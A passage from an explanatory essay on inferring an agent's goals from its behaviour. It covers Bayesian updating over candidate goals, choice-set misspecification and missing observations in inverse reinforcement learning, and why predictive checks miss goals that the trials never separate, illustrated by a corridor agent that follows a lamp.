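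Language models can give so many replies that there is no obvious equivalent of 18 out of 20. One possible substitute comes from *IR$^3$* (2026), which reconstructs a reward that explains how training on human feedback changed a model. The method mixes one reply from the trained model with several from the earlier version, and trains the reward function to pick out the trained model's. With three replies from the earlier version, guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. If the best reward investigators could build from their candidate goals did little better than that on new prompts, they would have reason to think the list was missing whatever training had changed.

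### Misfits with other causes

A candidate may also fail a check because the investigators are wrong about what the agent could do or see. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

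In simulations on small grids, a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how much the person minds lava and delay. The robot's hypotheses always included the true reward, so its errors came only from its assumptions about which routes the person could have chosen. If the person takes a route the robot had assumed was impossible, the robot immediately detects that something is wrong, but otherwise it may not.

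The most harmful case was when the robot wrongly believed the person could take the best route and also didn't know about some routes the person could take. The robot's average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 in a similar case where it knew about all of the person's routes. A few extreme runs out of 24 account for much of that average, and the median loss was zero. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly believed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it concluded that the person liked both lava and long walks. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. They also prove that under certain symmetry conditions, wrong assumptions about the options do no harm on average.

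The record may also lack something that the agent could see. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decisions can look poor if the data omit what the doctor observed. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. Investigators could use the size of that change as a rough guide. If it is small, a gap in the record is a better explanation than a missing goal. To make the corridor agent look like a perfect door-seeker, they would have to change the door's recorded position in 9 of the 20 trials, which is too many to explain by a few gaps in the record.

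### Adding the lamp

Suppose the investigators sort their misses, notice the lamp and add "go to the lamp" to the list. They take its prior out of the catch-all, as Wenmackers and Romeijn let their food inspector do, and shrink the listed goals by the same factor, so that their ratio doesn't change. A prior of 1 percent for the lamp, among the listed goals, leaves 49.5 percent for each of the others. The investigators then apply Bayes' rule to the old trials again:

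| Goal | Old prior | New prior | Likelihood | New posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the door | 50 percent | 49.5 percent | $3.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | about 1 in 8 million |
| Go right | 50 percent | 49.5 percent | $3.9 \times 10^{-12}$ | about 1 in 630 million |
| Go to the lamp | none | 1 percent | 0.12 | over 99.99 percent |

Both of the old goals now have negligible probability. Even if the agent had gone to the lamp in only 18 of the 20 trials, the posterior probability that the lamp is its goal would be over 99.99 percent.

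This works only if the investigators kept detailed notes. Once the food inspector suspected her test strips, she had to reinterpret her record of five infected dishes as a record of five dishes that appeared infected. If the corridor investigators had written down only "reached the door" or "missed the door", they couldn't have tested the lamp hypothesis on the old trials.

The 99.99 percent is also too high, because the investigators chose the lamp after seeing that it fit the choices. A search through notes on 1,000 irrelevant features would almost never find a perfect match by accident, but it would have about an 18 percent chance of finding a feature that matched at least 18 of the 20 choices. The investigators also couldn't give a 1 percent prior to whichever feature turned out to match, because giving 1 percent to each of 1,000 features would add up to 1,000 percent.

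Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found a related flaw in Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that its predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis, if that hypothesis is on the list. The proposal loses this guarantee because people could keep adding false hypotheses tailored to the data so far. Sterkenburg and De Heide restore a version of it by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data. In the corridor, the lamp hypothesis would then start at its prior of 1 percent, and only new trials could raise its probability.

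Investigators lose little by following this stricter rule. Suppose they run 20 new trials, and the agent goes to the lamp in 18 and to the door's side in 10. These results favor the lamp over the door by a factor of $9^8$, or about 43 million, so the lamp's posterior is again over 99.99 percent. A feature that had matched the old trials by accident would match at least 18 of the new ones only about once in 5,000 times. The investigators should also vary the lamp's properties, such as its brightness or texture, in case the agent is following one of them rather than the lamp itself.

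### Tests that can't reveal a missing goal

A predictive check reveals a missing goal only if that goal leads to different behavior from the listed ones in the trials that the investigators run. In training, the lamp was always above the door, so "reach the door" would have passed a check on any number of training runs. The next table shows what happens if the agent always goes to the lamp and the lamp is on the door's side in some of 20 trials:

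| Trials with the lamp on the door's side | Chance that a door-seeker with 10 percent errors would score that low |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 percent |
| 17 | 32 percent |
| 14 | 1.1 percent |
| 11 | 0.006 percent |

The investigators found the misfit because they had placed the lamp at random, independently of the door, although nobody suspected that the lamp mattered. They could also randomize everything else they can move, which requires a list of what is in the corridor but no hypothesis about the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, describes a proof that a reward inferred from sufficiently different environments carries over to new ones, even if the true reward remains ambiguous. But investigators can't vary a crack in the floor they haven't noticed, or a property they have no word for.

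More trials help only up to a point. If the lamp were on the door's side 85 percent of the time, the agent would go to the door's side in about 850 of 1,000 trials instead of the expected 900, which is too few to be chance. But an agent that wanted the door and made errors 15 percent of the time would produce the same count. To tell the two apart, the investigators would need to know where the lamp was in each of the 150 misses.
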